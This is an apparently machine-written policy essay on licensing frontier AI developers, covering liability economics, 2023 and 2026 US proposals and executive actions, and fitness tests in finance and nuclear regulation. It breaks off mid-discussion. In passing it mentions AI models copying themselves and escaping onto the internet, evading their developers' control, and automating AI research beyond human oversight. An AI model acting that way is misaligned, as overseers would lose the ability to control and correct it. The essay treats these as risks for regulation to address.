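# Licensing AI developers by whether they put safety before profit: criteria, enforcement and regulatory capture

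## What a licence does, and what "putting profit above safety" could mean

A licence is permission from a public authority to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority can refuse, limit, suspend or withdraw it. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), the English Parliament began licensing alehouses in 1552 to control the "abuses and disorders" in them. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and some company heads have proposed that only licensed companies be allowed to build or release the most capable AI models. The rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, the bills and executive actions of 2026 have made this a practical question.

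Some proposals would also deny a licence to any company that puts profit above safety. This condition is easy to agree with but hard to administer because, unlike a driving examiner, who only has to judge half an hour of driving, the licensing authority would have to predict how a company will act later, under pressure, when nobody from the authority is watching.

### Licences and the weaker tools

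The Brookings essay is by a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the American airwaves. He describes a licence as an act of exclusion, with duties for those who are let in. Most similar regulatory tools don't exclude anyone. If a developer only has to register, it tells the government that it exists and what it is building, but the government cannot refuse it. Under a disclosure duty, a company must publish information such as its test results, but it may carry on however bad they are. Under liability rules, anyone may start, and a court orders compensation if harm follows.

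Product certification is closer to a licence, since a seller may need the certificate before selling the product. The essay's example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC standards. Those standards concerned the toy's effects, not the toymaker's honesty.

Excluding developers through licensing takes substantial resources. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI brief on the same research, concludes that none of the four is straightforward. Licensing needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria, which could take years to set up.

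In the AI debate, "licensing" can mean two things. A company licence determines whether a firm may operate at all, like a banking licence. Model approval determines whether the firm may release a particular model, and is usually modelled on drug regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define "approval regulation" as control of a product through required experiments and a government permission that depends on them. The two kinds of licensing can be combined. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes separate licences for hardware, training and deployment. Microsoft would need one for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, and OpenAI would need one to train a model and another to release it.

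Only the company licence leaves much room to consider a developer's priorities, since a model that helps a novice make a pathogen does so whatever its makers wanted. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues against approval before release. If developers with full access to their own models cannot predict or eliminate the models' failures, it is unclear how a government office could certify a model as safe. The company licence avoids part of this objection because the authority only has to believe that the firm will deal properly with whatever it finds, though that is still a lot to believe.

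### Why a company's interest and the public's come apart

A developer collects the revenue from its model but bears only part of the harm. If the model helped someone cause an epidemic, most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from the company. Economists call this a negative externality, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) gives preventing "excessive negative externalities" as a reason for guardrails on AI.

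Competition adds to the pressure to release early. Suppose two developers would each like three more months of testing, provided the other waits too. If only one waits, it loses customers and perhaps investors, so each has a reason to release early even if nobody at either company is greedy. A rule that binds both removes this disadvantage, though either could still lose customers to a rival abroad that the rule doesn't cover.

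The law usually deals with externalities through lawsuits, which give a company a reason to avoid harm by making it pay for the harm it causes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell worked out when this is enough. In his model, a firm spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident does harm h. The best x for society minimises the total cost, x + p(x)h. At that level of spending, one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm.

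Now let the firm face lawsuits and nothing else. It has assets y, and the chance that anyone sues after an accident is q. Since it can't pay more than it owns, it minimises

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

The firm therefore takes the care that would be right for a harm of q · min(h, y). Unless a suit is certain and the firm can pay in full, this is less than the real harm, so the firm takes too little care.

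Some invented numbers illustrate the gap. Suppose a developer that spends nothing on care has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and that spending x million dollars divides this chance by 1 + x. Society would be best off if the developer spent $99 million, which would lower the chance to 1 in 10,000. A developer with $40 billion in assets that was certain to be sued would spend only $19 million, leaving a chance of 1 in 2,000. If it had only a one in four chance of being sued, it would spend $9 million, leaving a chance of 1 in 1,000. It would spend the same amounts to prevent a $10 trillion disaster, because it can't lose more than its $40 billion.

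Shavell thought both weaknesses were common. Even a large firm can often do more harm than it could pay for, and victims may not sue when the harm is hard to trace or spread over many people. A cyberattack carried out with the help of an AI model could well be hard to trace.

In Shavell's model, regulation is a standard of care that a firm must meet before it may engage in an activity, which is what a licence condition is. The firm must take this care whether or not it could pay for the harm it might cause, so the size of its assets doesn't matter. The drawback is that the authority doesn't know how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard suited to the average, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for riskier ones.

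Regulation works better than liability if firms' assets are small next to the harm they could cause, if suits are unlikely, or if the firms are much alike. Liability works better if firms can pay for the harm, will probably have to, and differ in ways that only they can see. In between, the best policy is to use both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the threat of suits pushes the riskier firms above the minimum. If that threat is weak enough, liability adds nothing. I think this is true of catastrophic harm from AI, while liability is better suited to harm from a chatbot's bad tax advice.

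Licensing has running costs that lawsuits don't. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a companion paper, lists administrative cost as one of four factors that should decide between liability and regulation, along with knowledge of the risk, ability to pay and the chance of escaping suit. One source of that cost is that a regulator ordinarily checks firms whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court examines a firm's care only after an accident (Shavell 2012). Regulators' lack of knowledge is also a severe problem in AI. Smith observes that machine learning expertise is mostly in industry and universities, and that the federal government lacks it.

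In Shavell's 1983 model, firms care only about minimising their own costs, but regulation still works because the model assumes they meet the standard. The model is therefore a good argument for a licence with safety conditions, but it gives no reason to examine a firm's priorities. Priorities start to matter where the authority can't see whether a firm is complying, because a company that cuts corners whenever doing so is profitable will cut them there.

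### Motive, structure and conduct

Nearly every company wants profit, so a licence that excluded all profit-seekers would exclude almost everyone. It is more useful to define a profit-first company narrowly, as one that would accept more risk to the public than the rules allow whenever doing so is profitable. This definition is hard to apply because no inspector can observe what a company would do. An authority has to look at something else, and there are three candidates.

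A regulator could look at motive, meaning what the company's leaders want. This is probably what most people mean when they accuse a company of greed. Motive is also the hardest to prove, and it can change when leaders are replaced.

A regulator could instead look at a developer's structure, meaning what its owners, charter and pay arrangements reward. An official can read the charter and the bonus scheme, but they don't show whether the people with power will respect the charter once doing so becomes expensive.

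Conduct is what the firm did when safety and profit conflicted. This comes closest to the definition, but it can only be judged from recorded conflicts. A new company has none, and a company that has never had to give up much for safety may look as good as one that has.

OpenAI in 2023 shows how motive, conduct and structure can support different conclusions. In May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee "I have no equity in OpenAI" and said he did the job because he loved it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. That counts in the company's favour on motive, although people want things other than shares. He also said that OpenAI had spent well over six months testing and adjusting GPT-4, then its newest model, between the end of training and release. That counts in its favour on conduct, if one accepts the company's own account. In November the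 board fired him, but within days he was back and five of the board's six members were gone, as Smith recounts. Whatever the quarrel was about, the board's power to dismiss the chief executive would have counted as a structural check on him before then, and now has to be counted as one that failed. An official applying a statute that said only "puts safety before profit" could grant or refuse the licence on these same facts.

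### The proposals of 2023

The licensing idea first got wide attention at that May hearing. Altman's first recommendation was an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and audits by independent experts. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency he had in mind could be American or global. He wanted licensing to apply as AI approached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and didn't think the models of the day needed it.

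Another witness, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, preferred model approval by something like the Food and Drug Administration. Before release, the developer would have to show outside scientists why the benefits outweigh the harms. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, but when Senator Lindsey Graham pressed her, she allowed that some tools might need a licence. Graham liked the threat in Altman's version, suggesting that a company that could lose its whole business would have an incentive to do things right.

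Anderljung and colleagues made the fuller argument the same year. The paper's 24 authors included academics and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of the firms that would need licences employed people who helped design them. The paper compares voluntary certification, which it expects to be insufficient, with penalties that a supervisory authority imposes after a breach and licences that a firm must obtain before it acts. It would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. A licence to release a model might not be enough, since thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally, so the paper also considers a licence to develop one. A footnote mentions that a government could license either the activity or the entity, but the paper doesn't discuss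 the choice further.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for an AI law on 7 September 2023, according to AGORA's database of AI legislation (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). Under the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants. The framework would also let injured people sue, so it combines licensing with liability much as Shavell recommended. It contains no test of what a company's leaders want or whom its charter serves.

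Critics responded quickly. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (June 2023), Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restricting the technology to licensed firms "only benefits incumbents", the companies already established when the rules are written. The Brookings essay supported Altman's call for standards and a new agency, but argued that the standards should apply to everyone who offers AI instead of a few licence holders.

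### Regulating the developer instead of each model

Most of these plans needed a way to define which AI work they covered. Altman had said a threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to set, though he would have preferred one based on capabilities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the law should target large companies instead of models.

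Their main evidence concerns SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question. Much of its ability therefore depends on computing power used after training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Better drafting would solve only part of the problem. Drafters would have to decide whether to count the computing power that generates artificial training data, whether to count a failed run twice if it has to restart, and whether to cover a model built to a more efficient design that a covered model discovered. A law could avoid these questions by naming dangerous abilities directly,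 but a developer could then stay outside the law by not looking for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any one model alone. A foreign government might steal a badly guarded algorithm. An unvetted employee might sabotage the safety systems. A developer might quietly abolish an internal governance mechanism. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens and a weak model that knows about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a drug already on the market does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does later, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think a widely used AI system is more like the bank's product. This seems right, since developers keep changing these systems after release.

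As an illustration, they draft a rule for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so the rule would cover a small group and exempt start-ups. A company might try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators have long experience with this tactic, and it would be easy to notice in such a small group.

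A harder objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to cheap models whose makers spend far less. The Brookings essay makes a similar point by noting that the FCC licenses broadcasters but still has to hunt for pirate radio transmitters in attics, and that anyone can download an open AI model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risks behind the frontier, but reply that the largest developers would still pose risks and need rules. That is true, but a company licence with a high spending threshold could work as intended and still leave a growing share of the danger unregulated.

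Their argument is about whom the law should cover, and it doesn't settle whether the law should require licences. They decline to choose among requirements that could range from regular disclosure to a regime like the one for nuclear plants, with operating licences, continuous inspection and security clearances for staff. They also don't propose judging a company's priorities. The things they want the law to be able to cover, such as governance procedures, security and the handling of internal models, are matters of structure and conduct, so officials wouldn't need to find out what a chief executive wants.

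## What the proposals of 2026 would license, and what they would judge

In the summer of 2026 the US government began clearing frontier models for release, although no law required developers to ask for clearance. By early December members of Congress had proposed three bills that would make some kind of check compulsory. The bills differ on who would test a model and when, but under all three the checks would cover models and safety procedures, not the company's priorities.

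### Clearance without a licensing law

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order expressly withheld authority for the "creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center is a left-leaning think tank critical of the administration, but much of its chronology comes from the order itself and from what OpenAI said at the time.

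Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Export controls normally limit what may leave the country, but a public chatbot has users everywhere, and the controls ended public access to both models. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns. Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

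While the controls were in force, OpenAI showed the government its launch plans for GPT-5.6 and what the model could do. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners it had disclosed to officials. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to reach general release as fast as it could. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could go ahead.

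The voluntary framework came last. The White House invited companies to review it at the start of August, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). The White House reportedly finished the framework within days but had still not published it on 13 October, when Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are one critic's view.

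He argues that no single step created a licensing regime but that together they amount to one. They may not be a licence in the strict sense, since it isn't clear that OpenAI would have broken any law by releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had seen two weeks earlier what Commerce could do to a competitor. The Center infers that OpenAI complied with this in mind, which is plausible but is a guess about motive from a single launch. OpenAI began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, but the phasing alone doesn't show who wanted it, since developers also stage launches for their own reasons.

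The Center also describes the export controls as a stark contradiction of the June order. The legal conflict is smaller than this suggests, because the disclaimer applied to one section of the order and export controls rest on older, separate legislation. Commerce could therefore use them without claiming any new power from the order. This is little comfort to developers, who had been assured that the order created no clearance requirement, yet within a month OpenAI was waiting for clearance.

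A real licensing statute would at least tell developers what they had to show. When the criteria are unpublished, neither developers nor the public can tell what officials are judging, including whether it is the model or the company. Since February the Defense Department had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic, which the administration wanted to designate a "supply chain risk". Nobody outside the government can rule out that this fight influenced the June controls. Commerce may also have imposed them purely because of what the two models could do, and the Center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

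The Center gives a more alarming hypothetical example, in which officials name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, and refuse the Democrats. It has no evidence that this has happened. As a remedy, it proposes a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

### The September accord and its December deadlines

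In late September the administration turned from individual models to the companies that make them. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, enough power for the staff who oversee those controls, outside assessment, and an independent board committee to review progress.

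Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. He praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said that it would be very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models. Auditors do face that difficulty, yet the plan relies partly on outside audits.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety". If he is right, a licence that tests a company's priorities is unnecessary, because safety and profit will never conflict. But Duball's article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Although this is one newspaper's account of one company, it describes the kind of conflict Huang denies.

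The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies then agreed on deadlines with the Super Intelligence Force, the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By then SpaceX had replaced xAI on the list of signatories. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee.

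The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on the last day of December and convene its committee a month later, when the committee would have very little to read. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that missed every date would break no law and could keep releasing models.

Still, the accord is relevant to a fitness test, a licence condition that judges a company's character, management and record as well as its product. In the accord, companies promise to give safety staff enough authority and to have directors who are independent of management check their work. These are matters of company structure that a licensing authority could also examine. Under the accord, though, the companies themselves decide what counts as keeping their promises.

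### The bills on the table in December

In late September the president still opposed federal legislation on AI, according to Duball. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which should make hearings and votes easier to arrange, but the president can still veto any bill that passes.

Even so, the bills have become stronger. In mid-September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, roughly an obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a power to block unsafe models. In return, the draft would have overridden state AI laws. The three bills of early December also include such a power, but would leave stronger state laws standing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

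In their comparison, each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up evaluations for advanced AI, and would let the government stop a dangerous model. The table compares the bills with the administration's practice since June.

| | What it covers | What triggers a check | What officials judge | Who tests, and who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive practice since June 2026 | Frontier models, under a framework the White House has not published | A planned launch, or alarm about a model already in use | National security risk; no published criteria | Government reviews; Commerce can use export controls |
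| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Advanced AI models | Release | The model | Independent verification organisations test; no release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier models and how their developers build them | Deployment, inside the company or outside it | The model, against government standards; the developer's safety procedures | Government evaluators test; the Commerce Secretary can block |
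| Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Advanced AI models | Evaluations arranged by the new regulator | The model's danger, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations test; the government can block |

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is the clearest case of model approval, since a developer would need permission before each release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as in effect formalising what the administration already does. The trigger for review would stay the same, but a federal statute would now require permission, and this is the important change because a developer who released a model without it would be breaking the law.

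The bill leaves testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government approves to check developers. This partly answers the complaint that the federal government has too few people who understand machine learning. It is a weaker answer to the American Enterprise Institute's objection that developers themselves can't predict how their models will fail, because a private tester would know no more than the developers do.

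Tying approval to release also means that nobody checks a model while a company is using it only internally, a gap that Anderljung and colleagues pointed out in 2023. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside companies and wanted legislation to require this of every company.

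### The SAFE AI Act

Of the drafts, the SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) does the most to close this gap. Two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, are sponsoring it with a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, making it the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later.

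The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. A model would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block it if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, summarises the outline's other elements, which include compulsory safety frameworks (documents setting out how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do about them), incident reporting and civil penalties.

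Hashim and colleagues consider another provision the most important. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that evaluates AI models, require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to stay within those limits. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

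If the law controls only releases, two rivals waiting for approval can still race each other inside their own data centres. A limit on growth would restrict them there too. Setting that limit would be difficult, however, because someone has to decide how to measure capability, and such measures quickly become outdated, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's account of how o1 slipped past a computing threshold shows.

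The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability is more likely to work here than against a catastrophe, because if a model breaks into another company's systems, the victim may well know who did it and the developer can probably pay. Existing law may not be clear on whether a developer can defend itself by pointing out that its model acted autonomously. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach in which, according to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that it can't. The draft would deal with that question by statute.

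Its main weakness is the timetable. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. By comparison, OpenAI went from the limited launch of GPT-5.6 to the first phase of GPT-6 Astra in ten weeks. During those 18 months the government could stop models but would lack most of the measures for judging them. This is close to the present situation, except that Congress would have consented to it. Jacobs does describe the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

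### Two versions of the FRONTIER Act

Two different bills are called the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the original, H.R. 9925, and introduced it with Scott Franklin of Florida on 23 July. Its cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill's duties varied with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They included risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill also aimed to set uniform national standards so that rules would not vary by state.

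The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines risk to include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and conduct such as murder, assault, extortion or theft. It excludes information that anyone can find in much the same form elsewhere, so a developer wouldn't answer for a model that repeats a chemistry textbook. But the other source can't be a foundation model, the general kind of AI model on which chatbots run, so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives it too. The text also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute.

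Trahan's revised bill, as it stood in December, would leave stronger state laws in force. She was still talking to Obernolte, who hadn't formally joined it. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model.

A power to block without binding standards would let a regulator respond to whatever the evaluations find, whereas standards written in 2027 might be obsolete by the time they applied. But developers would find it hard to know in advance what will pass, and officials would have more room to be inconsistent, which is the complaint about the executive's practice.

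### Plans from campaigners and developers

The campaign group ControlAI wants licences in three tiers. Tiered licensing lets an authority set stricter requirements for riskier work than for the rest, which avoids some of the problems with the single standard in Shavell's model. To put work in the right tier, the authority still needs to know a good deal about the risk before it has examined any developer closely.

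OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in June 2026, the same month that each experienced government control of a release. OpenAI's blueprint provides for evaluation of models but gives no power to block them. It is therefore not a licence, because the developer still makes the final decision. An evaluation could still deter a company from releasing a model after a bad result, since the company would have trouble telling a court or its customers that it hadn't known. But this deterrent has the same weaknesses as any other threat of a lawsuit.

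Anthropic's framework would let the government block a model only after its developer had committed one of a list of violations. Companies would know the rules in advance, and officials would have to prove a breach instead of predicting a disaster. But a developer that had broken none of the listed rules could release a very dangerous model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's later draft bill, which leaked in October, is weaker than the July FRONTIER Act.

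### What becomes of a company's priorities

Neither the sponsors' accounts of the three bills nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison contains a test of whether a company puts safety before profit. Officials would ask what a model can do, whether it meets a standard, and whether the developer has followed the required procedures. None of the bills is described as letting officials refuse permission because of a company's ownership, its pay arrangements or its leaders' intentions. The plans from OpenAI and Anthropic don't add such a test either. OpenAI's plan provides for evaluating models, and Anthropic's provides for examining breaches.

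Several of the proposals regulate companies without judging their character. The July FRONTIER Act based a developer's duties on its size, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. SAFE would put officials inside companies to test models.

Suppose two companies submit equally capable models, and both pass. At one company, managers overruled the safety team three times to meet the launch date and were lucky. The other delayed its launch twice to fix problems its own staff had found. Under MONITOR, as described, both models would get approval on the same terms, even though the difference between the companies would matter for the next model and for everything the tests missed.

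The sponsors have a reasonable answer to this. Jacobs wants a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", and Maloy wants companies to show that they've done the necessary work before wide use. If officials can test every important model against a sound standard, it hardly matters whether its developer is greedy, because even a company that puts profit first can't gain much by cutting corners if the tests will catch it. Leaving motive out also keeps officials from arguing over a chief executive's sincerity, or from using such an argument as cover for punishing a company they dislike. The dispute between the administration and Anthropic shows that this danger is more than theoretical.

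But the answer is only as reliable as the tests, and it is least reliable where the company knows much more than the official does. Under a release permit, that includes everything a developer does with a model before asking for approval. SAFE would narrow this gap by testing models before internal use. Its limits on growth could also show officials how a developer acts when safety costs it money, though the drafters may not have intended this. A developer that was falling behind a rival would have to choose between keeping to the limit it had agreed to and making more money. If it kept to the limit, or was caught exceeding it, officials would have a record of its choice, and such records are otherwise scarce.

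An evaluator under the SAFE draft who worked in a company's offices for a year might well find out that managers ignore the safety team. But if the model passed its tests and the company had broken no rule, nothing in the published descriptions of the draft would let the Commerce Secretary refuse permission for that reason.

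## How other industries judge whether a company is fit to hold a licence

None of the AI bills of 2026 would let officials refuse a developer because of its character. British financial regulators, American nuclear regulators and Australian casino regulators already have this power. They can turn away a company with sound technical plans if they don't trust it to carry them out. Each of these industries has had a hard case involving a large firm, and none of those firms lost its licence for good.

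### Finance: the "fit and proper" firm

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how British financial firms behave. A firm needs permission from the FCA, or from the Bank of England's supervisory arm, before it can do regulated business, so the permission is in effect a licence. To get and keep it, a firm must meet the condition in the FCA's *COND 2.5 Suitability*, which requires the firm to be "a fit and proper person having regard to all the circumstances".

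Parliament listed some of those circumstances, including the firm's connections with other people, the complexity of its business, whether its managers have enough skill and "act with probity", and whether it will run its affairs soundly and prudently. Officials also consider whether the firm has given the FCA the information it asked for, and how it did so. A firm could hurt its case by producing every document only after three letters from its lawyers.

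Most of the factors in the FCA's guidance concern a firm's record, such as criminal convictions, past investigations, broken rules and licences that other authorities refused or withdrew. Some concern its structure, such as whether the board has members from outside the management and whether information reaches the people in charge. None concerns how much the firm values profit, and stated values hardly feature. The closest the guidance comes to assessing values is a hiring policy designed to keep out dishonest people, and an inspector can at least check whether the firm follows it.

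Officials have plenty of discretion. They can consider breaches of industry codes as well as of laws, weighing the code's standing and whether the firm "flouted or ignored" it. A similar rule for AI would let a licensing authority consider a developer's breach of its own safety framework or of the September accord, even though neither is binding.

Under the guidance, officials can also assess a firm with no record by looking at the people connected with it, including whether any of them has been dismissed from a position of trust, disqualified as a director or asked to resign in circumstances that cast doubt on their honesty. Doubts about these people, individually or as a group, can make the firm unsuitable. FCA officials decide, and a firm that disagrees can take the decision to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA.

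### Named managers, and the Staley case

A separate regime holds individuals accountable. After the 2008 crisis, senior bankers could say, often plausibly, that they hadn't known what their subordinates were doing. Parliament introduced the regime for banks in 2016 and extended it to most other financial firms at the end of 2019.

Under the regime, each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and needs the regulator's approval before starting the job. The main criteria in the FCA's *Fit and Proper test for Employees and Senior Personnel sourcebook* (2018) are honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. The check takes place on appointment, every year after that, and whenever something material changes, according to *The FCA Fit & Proper Test*, a guide by the recruitment firm FD Capital. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's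 area, the FCA can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove the failure, and Parliament dropped an earlier plan that would have made managers prove their innocence.

The best-known case concerns Jes Staley, who became chief executive of Barclays in 2015. The next year, an anonymous letter criticised someone he had hired, and Staley told the bank's security staff to find out who wrote it. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence, but they did not find that he lacked integrity, and he kept his job for three more years. In 2023 the FCA banned him from senior posts in finance because he had approved a letter that misled it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Upper Tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

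The misleading letter led to the ban, although anyone worried about safety would probably find the hunt for a whistleblower more alarming, since staff who fear exposure stop reporting problems. The regulator's reasoning is understandable, because the regulator sees only a small part of what a bank does and has to rely on what managers tell it. But a test that gives so much weight to honesty with officials only partly measures priorities.

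The range of relevant conduct is also growing. Mondaq's *FCA Resets the NFM Standard*, a legal commentary, describes a rule due from 1 September 2026 that brings more non-financial misconduct at firms other than banks under the FCA's conduct rules. Until then, the rules cover such misconduct only if it is connected with the firm's financial activities. How managers treat colleagues may be some evidence of whether staff dare to disagree with them, but a judgement about safety would need much more.

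### Nuclear power: the character of Houston Lighting and Power

The US Atomic Energy Act lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) demand the information it needs to judge "the character of the applicant", as well as the applicant's technical and financial qualifications. Neither the Act nor the NRC's regulations define "character". In the early 1980s, a licensing board of three administrative judges had to work out what the word meant for a Texas power company.

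Houston Lighting and Power was the lead owner of the South Texas Project, two reactors under construction near Bay City. Its contractor, Brown & Root, was designing and building the plant and managing the project, although it had no experience with nuclear plants when it started, according to the Texas Observer's *The STNP Record* (1983). NRC's *In the Matter of Houston Lighting & Power Company, et al* (1985) counts more than seventy inspections and investigations over about six years, and more than forty notices that the company had broken a rule or a commitment.

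A special investigation that ended in February 1980 found 22 further violations and confirmed that people on the site had harassed and intimidated quality inspectors. NRC staff proposed a $100,000 penalty and ordered the company to show why safety-related construction should not stop. The company paid and accepted most of the findings. Two citizens' groups asked for a hearing, and the NRC's commissioners told the licensing board to decide early whether the record was bad enough to refuse an operating licence. They wrote that either "abdication of responsibility" to a contractor or "abdication of knowledge" about the construction could be enough.

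The board's decision, published in the NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984), separated competence from character. Competence meant having the knowledge, skill and organisation to build and run the plant safely. Character included how likely the company was to use that competence to meet the safety standards. An applicant needed both, so the board thought even the most technically qualified company should be refused a licence if it was unlikely to apply what it knew. The worry about a profit-first company is very similar, since it may know how to be safe and decide not to pay for it.

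One of the citizens' groups wanted the board to assess six traits: foresight, judgment, perception, resolve, integrity and values. The board replied that this would only replace one label with many, and instead inferred the company's character from its past and present performance. It looked at how well the company had followed the rules, how it had reacted when inspectors found problems and whether it had been truthful. Honesty mattered most because the NRC couldn't inspect everything and depended on companies for accurate information.

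The hearings began in May 1981 and ran on and off until June 1982, producing more than 10,000 pages of transcript. All the witnesses came from the company's side or the NRC's staff. The citizens' groups cross-examined them but called none of their own.

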